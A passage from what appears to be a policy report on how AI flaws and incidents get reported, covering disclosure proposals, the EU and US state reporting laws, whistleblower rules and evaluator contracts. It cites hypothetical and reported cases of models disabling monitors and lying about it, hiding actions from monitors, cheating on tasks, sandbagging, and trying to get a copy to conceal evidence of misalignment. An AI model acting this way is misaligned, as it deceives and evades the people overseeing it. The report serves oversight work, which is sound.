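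Carlini had begun his career as a penetration tester, a field that had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. With AI models, he simply wrote a research paper and posted it online. He gave the example of a flaw in a model that other companies' software uses through a connection called an API. A researcher should tell the developer and perhaps every company that has built a product on the model, but has no list of those companies. Carlini wanted better norms for such cases.

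Other speakers disagreed about how far AI flaw reporting could follow the customs used for software. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, thought that finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes AI testing, considered AI harder to evaluate because its behavior varies from one run to the next and the causes of harm are hard to isolate. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, a modified version of the software process that would include a way to settle disputes over whether a behavior is a flaw.

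Researchers also feared punishment for looking for flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that the law protected testing for security flaws better than testing for problems such as bias or harmful answers. A researcher who broke into a chatbot's database might therefore have a stronger legal defense than one who got the chatbot to insult people.

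### "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough"

The fullest proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, came in March 2025 from 34 authors, including Longpre, Klyman, Carlini, Ghosh, Chowdhury and employees of Google and Microsoft. It identified three obstacles to fixing flaws in general-purpose AI: researchers had no culture of reporting them, developers had few channels for receiving reports, and outside testers had no legal protection.

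In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of their paper, Longpre and Appel write that these obstacles led many researchers to report nothing or to tell only one developer. Shayne Longpre, a co-first author of the paper, said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that researchers usually either emailed a developer privately and never heard of the flaw again, or shamed the company on social media, and that neither approach ensured a fix.

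Telling one developer about a flaw is often not enough, because many AI flaws are "transferable", meaning that models with similar designs or training data tend to share them.

The authors' first recommendation was a standard flaw report, modeled on those in software security. It asks for:

- the system concerned and the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it
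- the policies that the behavior violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is
- for flaws in a model's output, statistics on how often the output appears

The last item addresses a problem that software reports seldom have, which is that one example doesn't show how often the flaw occurs. Suppose a researcher has a screenshot of a chatbot telling someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. That could be a rare accident. If she runs 200 similar conversations and gets the bad advice in 12, she can report a rate of 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.5 to 10 percent. The developer can repeat the test after its fix to see whether the rate has fallen. It can also compare her prompts with what real users ask, which she can't do.

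The policies field may cause more argument. Whether an AI model's answer is a flaw can depend on what the company has promised, whereas a software crash is plainly a fault. Naming a policy gives the developer a standard it can't easily dismiss as the researcher's personal taste. But a developer with vague or lenient policies would have fewer reportable flaws, unless the recipient accepted other standards too.

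The second recommendation was for developers to run disclosure programs. Many developers offered only an email address. The programs would have an interface where researchers could report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw. Developers would accept reports of safety problems as well as security ones, and would publish rules on how researchers may test. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly.

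In return, researchers would get a safe harbor, a promise that the company won't sue or ban people who test and report in good faith. Longpre and Appel explain that researchers need this protection because terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a broad reading of either ban could cover ordinary research. They suggest that a company should refrain from legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its testing rules, so researchers wouldn't have to prove good intentions. But a developer's safe harbor wouldn't bind a prosecutor, or another business whose product the researcher tested along with the model.

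The most ambitious recommendation was an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send it one report, and the center would pass the report to everyone who could help, which might include suppliers of the training data, developers of the affected models, sites that host the models, makers of apps that use them and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle developers' requests for more time.

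With such a center, Carlini would not have had to work out who was affected in his API case. The center would have some of CERT/CC's authority over publication, but a report with so many recipients could easily leak. The proposal notes that transferable flaws make early reporting riskier. A center would have to decide case by case whether a small app maker needs the full method or only a warning.

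### What had been adopted by late 2026

In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, an open-source form that implements the standard report for any general-purpose AI system (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Reporters must fill in only six fields. Early questions ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the form then shows only the relevant fields. It does not accept material involving child sexual abuse, which can be illegal even to possess, and directs people to the proper authorities instead.

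In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. They concluded that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" its software equivalent.

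FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose among dozens of recipients, but at its release only a few organizations had agreed to accept reports from it directly. One of them, CERT/CC, handles these reports through its usual disclosure process, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. This arrangement is the closest to the proposed coordination center, but it still depends on developers choosing to cooperate, and FLARE-AI doesn't prepare the reports that regulators require.

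Industry groups have been building other channels. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information with each other. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Such arrangements may spread warnings quickly among companies, but they don't help outsiders judge whether a company acted on a warning.

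Disclosure programs have spread unevenly. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, as the 2025 paper had recommended. The bounty covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programs for certain kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

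*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both required researchers to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and get consent before telling anyone else. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

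Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Google may be right that the general weakness will take long-term work to fix, but that is a poor reason to refuse reports of particular methods, since its engineers could at least use them to decide what to block first.

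Anthropic's program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much closer to the 2025 proposal. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of launch over its cyber capabilities. The program pays nothing and covers only one model and one kind of harm.

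Legal protection for researchers remains mostly voluntary. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, published standard safe harbor wording for good-faith AI research, but it protects researchers only where a company has adopted it. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review on the Disclose.io blog, found that none of the ten state frontier AI bills it covered includes a safe harbor for security researchers who use AI in their work.

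### Why these proposals did less for contracted evaluators

Most of these proposals were meant for people who test a model without an agreement with its developer. Longpre and Appel call these people third-party evaluators, and call those hired by the developer second-party evaluators. ARC was closer to a second-party evaluator in 2023, as are most external evaluators today.

A hired evaluator already has permission to probe the model and knows whom to call at the company. A safe harbor protects the evaluator from claims under the ordinary terms of service but doesn't release it from a nondisclosure agreement it has signed. Sending CERT/CC a standard flaw report about an unreleased model could therefore breach its contract. Reporting anonymously would do little to hide its identity when only two or three organizations have had access to the model.

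Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower nondisclosure agreements. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. They could also notify governments, and other developers whose models had the same flaw. The proposal concerns bounty programs, but the same clauses would fit an evaluation contract. They would have given ARC the right to notify a government, which it lacked in 2023, but not the responsibility to do so.

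Evaluators can take on some of that responsibility themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires them to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce, a research organization that tests AI systems, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to giving developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including the most severe jailbreaks. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly defined, likely to cause concrete harm soon, and open to a specific technical fix. Transluce puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category and reserves the freedom to publish good-faith research. Such a policy can't override a stricter contract, but an evaluator can show it to a developer before signing and refuse terms that conflict with it.

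## The reporting laws of 2025 and 2026: deadlines for developers, gaps for evaluators

By late 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a government. None of these laws puts the same duty on external evaluators. On December 5, 2026, only the EU's rules and California's were in force.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline for the first report | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
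|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since January 1, 2026 |
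| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new state office | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk to life | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk to life | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027; some duties start in 2028 |

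The state laws share most of their definitions. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer covered by California's or New York's law will almost certainly be covered by Illinois's too if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in that state.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

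- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by that date. The Act let the AI Office start fining developers in August 2026.

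Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline for a death is probably longer than for an infrastructure disruption because authorities can still limit a disruption that is spreading, while a death usually takes longer to connect to a model.

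The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day rule also applies when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

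The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A developer that hasn't signed still has to report "without undue delay", but it can argue about what that means. Even signatories have some leeway, because the Code leaves the criteria for reporting a serious incident unclear, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

Evaluators get more from the Code than from any of the American laws. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided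 they follow certain rules, including the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

This last promise resembles the fixed deadlines used in software security, and it is much better for evaluators than a contract that requires the developer's approval. But the evaluator isn't a party to the Code, so if a developer broke the promise, the evaluator would probably have to persuade the AI Office to act.

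The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and to include the external evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Evaluators' findings reach the AI Office mainly this way, because most findings are not serious incidents. For example, a model that gives a tester workable instructions for making a pathogen has not yet harmed anyone. But a strict nondisclosure agreement could keep the evaluator's report out of the submission, leaving the AI Office with only the developer's description of it.

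Evaluators have no formal part in EU incident reporting, apart from the AI Office's powers to appoint experts and receive alerts from a scientific panel. They can use the channels that signatories must provide for users and other third parties to report incidents. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, so a developer could learn of an incident from an evaluator's published paper.

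### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
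- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions discussed below

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts such harm only if it happens in certain ways, including when a model gives expert-level help with weapons, carries out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

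California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police or a public safety agency instead of the Office. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones can be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

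The list of incidents is narrow. If thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item, however large the company's losses. Apart from the deception clause, the definition covers only events that have already done harm, so a dangerous capability does not count as an incident, even if an evaluator has clearly demonstrated it.

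SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to warn a company that a model has attacked or a rival developer whose model may have the same fault. The Office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the incidents anonymized and combined.

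External evaluators can report incidents to the state themselves, since members of the public can submit reports confidentially through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports. Using the portal also doesn't release an evaluator from a nondisclosure agreement under SB 53, so an evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research would have to check its contract before reporting.

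### The exclusion for behavior in evaluations

The deception clause is the part of SB 53 closest to what evaluators look for, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model would switch off its own monitoring. The evaluator gives the model a goal, plants a memo announcing that the company will soon replace the model, and leaves the monitor's settings where the model can change them. The model disables the monitor and later denies it. The developer has nothing to report, because the evaluator designed the test to elicit this behavior.

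The exception makes sense because evaluators run such tests hundreds of times, often with contrived prompts, and a state office could learn little from a separate report on every success. A reporting duty would also discourage developers from testing for deception, since they could avoid reporting by not testing, and less testing would be much worse than some missing reports.

But California has excluded the results of deliberate tests from the only reporting trigger that doesn't require someone to have been hurt. This is a considerable drawback because models that deceive their developers may be hard to catch in ordinary use, so such tests are likely to provide much of the early evidence.

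Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose an evaluator is measuring a model's programming skill, and the model looks up the answers and alters a log to hide this from the developer's monitor. The test wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the exception doesn't seem to apply, but the developer could still argue that one instance of cheating doesn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and it is debatable whether a test designed to elicit hacking is also designed to elicit deception.

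The clause may also not cover sandbagging. A model that deliberately fails an outside evaluator's test has deceived the evaluator, but the clause requires deception "against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. An evaluator could argue that its test is one of the developer's controls, especially if the developer's safety policy relies on it. This argument seems reasonable, but a developer would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

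Evaluators could prevent some of these disputes by recording before each test which behaviors it is designed to elicit. Any other behavior would then be easier to identify as outside the exception. If a model disables a monitor in a test and the exception covers it, the developer can still search its records for the same behavior in ordinary use, and a match could be reportable. SB 53 doesn't specifically require that search.

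Some excluded findings will reach the state by slower routes. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator's private finding can therefore matter legally even if nobody has to report it. If a developer has read that its model disabled a monitor and then says publicly that tests found no such behavior, it would have trouble arguing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

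### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it to match California's law. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amending bill, S 8828, cut those amounts, narrowed the range of developers covered and moved enforcement to January 1, 2027, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) describes. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by an AI model.

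The 72-hour deadline survived the negotiations, even though Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. The event that starts the 72 hours is less clear. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), developers must report an incident or a reasonable belief that one has occurred, whereas California requires that an incident has definitely taken place. But *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes wording that starts the period when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. Both accounts date from December 2025, before the amendment.

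The trigger for the reporting period matters more than whether the period is 72 hours or 15 days. If the period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, the developer can investigate for a month and still report on time. If it starts at a reasonable belief, an evaluator's credible warning might be enough to start it. Like California, New York will let members of the public report incidents, according to IRMI.

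Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315. Its incident rules resemble New York's. Latham & Watkins list the safety framework and the audits as the duties delayed until January 1, 2028, which suggests the 72-hour rule takes effect a year earlier with the rest of the Act.

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act and any other material it reasonably needs. But the developer may make auditors work on its premises, stop them from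 copying documents or taking notes, and bind them to confidentiality.

Suppose an auditor working under those terms finds an incident that the developer never reported. The auditor must describe material failures to comply, so the incident should appear in the audit report. But that report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's copy also comes from the developer and is redacted, according to Latham & Watkins. The developer provides it only on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An annual audit might therefore reveal a missed 72-hour report many months after it was due.

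### No federal law yet

Congress has neither required AI developers to report incidents nor overridden the state laws. The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws in other ways. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules implicitly override some of them. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and SB 53 remains in force. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead.

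Several members of Congress have proposed federal reporting duties. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would cover findings that the state laws miss, since a capability can be dangerous before anyone has used it.

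The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. House leaders sent it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the deadline at 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. But the bill keeps California's exception for evaluations.

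It would also create the first federal reporting duty for an outside reviewer. The very largest developers would each have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures continuously. If that organization determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The duty wouldn't apply to a nonprofit that tests a model under an ordinary contract, or to a reviewer who finds a serious risk that isn't imminent.

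As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing their own new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

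### When a developer knows what its evaluator knows

All of these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, and an evaluator may know it first. Suppose an evaluator is reading records of a developer's internal AI agents. On March 1 it sees that one agent has been disguising its actions from the developer's monitor during ordinary work, in a way that suggests a serious risk. The evaluator checks its analysis and tells the developer on March 11. The developer's staff investigate and reach the same conclusion on March 21. The deadline depends on which of these dates starts the reporting period.

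| Date on which the developer is taken to know | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, when the evaluator sees the behavior | March 16 | March 4 |
| March 11, when the evaluator tells the developer | March 26 | March 14 |
| March 21, when the developer confirms it | April 5 | March 24 |

SB 53's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but the law doesn't define the word. March 11 seems the most natural discovery date if the evaluator's message is clear and includes the evidence. A developer could argue for March 21, saying it had only an allegation until its staff confirmed it. This argument is stronger under a law whose deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, and weaker under one whose deadline starts at a reasonable belief. In the EU, the Code covers reasonable suspicion of a causal link, so a developer would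 struggle to justify waiting for a full investigation.

The earliest date requires a legal argument that the evaluator's knowledge counts as the developer's. Under agency law, a company is often treated as knowing what its agents learn in the course of their work. California's Civil Code applies this to facts that an agent ought to pass on if acting in good faith and with ordinary care. But an agent acts on a company's behalf and under its control, while a good external evaluator is supposed to be independent of the company. The more independent the evaluator is, the weaker the case that the developer already knew what the evaluator had found.

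If someone on an embedded evaluator's staff mentions the disguised actions to the engineer responsible for the monitor, the company has probably learned of them at that point, whether or not a formal report follows. If the evaluator has only read the record, it is much less clear whether the company has learned of them. The developer already had the same record, but a company can store a record without discovering everything in it.

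Data protection law addresses a similar problem more directly. When a European company hires another firm to process personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that firm to tell the company about a breach without undue delay. European regulators generally treat the company as aware of the breach once it has been told, which starts its own 72-hour reporting deadline. The AI laws contain only the equivalent of the company's duty, which falls on the developer. Unless a contract requires prompt notice, an evaluator could wait weeks to tell the developer about an incident without breaking these laws or making the developer late.

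A contract can affect when a developer discovers an incident, although it can't extend the statutory deadline after discovery. For example, an agreement might require the evaluator to deliver all its findings in one report at the end of a six-week test, or to finish its statistical analysis before raising any concern. Either requirement could have an innocent purpose, such as avoiding false alarms, but it would also make the legal reporting period start later. The published excerpts from OpenAI's agreements contain no such terms.

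If a developer wrote a contract to avoid learning of incidents, a court might treat the developer as though it had known, but that purpose would be difficult to prove. In Europe, Article 55 requires developers to keep track of incidents as well as report them, so a developer that arranged not to hear about them would risk breaching that duty. The European Commission expects companies to set up processes for recording relevant information before an incident happens, because such information is easily lost, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has also tried to make early reports less risky by clarifying that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

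Developers could also give an evaluator's deadline some legal force without a new law, by writing it into the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Large frontier developers must publish this framework, which describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe the same penalty as one that fails to report. So if a company promised in its framework that evaluators would pass on signs of an incident within 24 hours, and then signed contracts that prevented this, California's attorney general could sue. SB 53 doesn't require companies to make that promise.

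### Whistleblower protection and nondisclosure agreements

Whistleblower laws protect individuals who report wrongdoing or danger, and they can override a promise of confidentiality. They may give an evaluator's staff another way to warn a government, but most were written for a company's own employees.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop a "covered employee" from taking certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act, and from retaliating against employees who do so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency and reporting rules. A nondisclosure agreement can still prevent the employee from giving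 the same information to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

The statute defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but doesn't specify whose employee. An evaluator's staff fit this definition fairly well, so one of them could argue that the developer's nondisclosure agreement can't stop her from going to the attorney general.

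The rest of the evidence, however, suggests that the law protects only the developers' own employees. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, describes the protection that way. Another provision requires each developer either to post a notice in its workplaces or to notify all covered employees of their rights every year, which makes most sense if they work for that developer. An earlier draft protected "employees and contractors", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), but the legislature removed contractors before passing the bill. A court could easily conclude that it meant to exclude them. An embedded evaluator who works under the developer's daily direction might have a better claim to count as its employee, but relying on that argument without legal advice could put the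 evaluator's career at risk.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is much broader. It protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including self-employed contractors and the staff of a company's contractors and suppliers. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act, and under the Act's original timetable the article took effect on August 2, 2026. A worker may report to the authorities without telling the developer first. Her report doesn't violate a nondisclosure agreement if she has reasonable grounds to believe it is necessary to reveal a breach, and no contract can waive that right. She can go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

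The Directive also offers some protection to the evaluator as an organization. Developers may not retaliate against a legal entity that the whistleblower works for, and the Directive's examples of retaliation include canceling a contract for services early. If a developer ended a testing contract because an evaluator's employee reported a breach, the evaluator could also have a claim.

This protection has two limits. First, the Directive covers actual or likely breaches of the law, and many alarming findings involve no breach. A developer may lawfully have an unreleased model that can help design a weapon, provided it meets its duties to assess and limit the risk. An employee who reported that capability would be protected only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had failed in one of those duties. Second, the Directive takes effect through national laws, and it isn't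 clear how far these would help someone who works for a Californian evaluator, under a contract governed by Californian law, in a developer's San Francisco office.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap in the United States. It would protect independent contractors as well as current and former employees, and would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights. A tester whom a developer hires directly would probably qualify. Coverage is less clear in the usual arrangement, where the tester works for an organization that has the contract.

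The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, does cover evaluators' staff. It protects any individual from liability under trade secret law for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. But it protects only reports about suspected violations, and it doesn't expressly cancel a contractual promise of secrecy, so a developer might still sue for breach of contract.

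An evaluator's employee who has seen a developer hide a reportable incident therefore has reasonable protection in Europe, but her protection in California is uncertain. If she has seen only a dangerous capability that the developer is handling lawfully, she has very little protection in either place, and the evaluator could tell a government only if its contract allowed it.

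## August 2025 to June 2026: what evaluation agreements allowed evaluators to say

Few full contracts between AI developers and external evaluators are public, partly because their terms can be confidential. An excerpt OpenAI published in November 2025, for example, lists the agreement's terms among the information an evaluator must keep confidential. Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from OpenAI's excerpts and notes METR attached to its reports. METR worked with several developers during this period, so its notes allow a rough comparison of their terms, though other evaluators may have signed different ones.

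### What OpenAI could remove or block

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. The excerpts use "Supplier" for the evaluator in one place and "Researcher" in another, so they probably come from at least two contracts, and perhaps no evaluator signed them all.

Suppose a tester gets instructions for a dangerous experiment from an early version of a model in July, and OpenAI releases a later version in August. One excerpt treats every unreleased version as non-public, so the July answer would stay confidential after the launch. Another ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. The quickest way for the tester to disclose such an answer would be to repeat the test on the released model, because the same excerpt exempts noncommercial research based on the publicly available version.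 That wouldn't work if the released model's safeguards blocked the answer, or if OpenAI used the model only internally.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong. METR had taken out:

- further details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered
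- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1

According to Sato, none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. OpenAI heard from METR six days before the public did, through the interim report. The published excerpts don't require such a report, so METR may have sent it because it was useful.

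METR described OpenAI's rights more fully in June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. It could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

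In practice, OpenAI allowed METR to publish some unflattering findings. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, which made the results very hard to interpret. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

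These disclosures are good evidence that OpenAI did not use its approval right to remove all criticism, but weaker evidence that the right had no effect, because outsiders can't see what an evaluator decided not to write.

### The assurance checklist

An evaluator that can only query a model cannot see how the developer trained it. This matters because METR relies partly on the model's written reasoning to judge whether the model is deliberately underperforming. If a developer had trained the model to keep suspicious content out of that reasoning, the absence of such content would be only weak evidence that the model was not underperforming on purpose.

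METR dealt with this problem in the GPT-5 evaluation by asking OpenAI to confirm a list of facts that METR could not check. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). These answers are an early form of attestation, in which a developer formally states that a fact is true and an evaluator may then rely on that statement in public.

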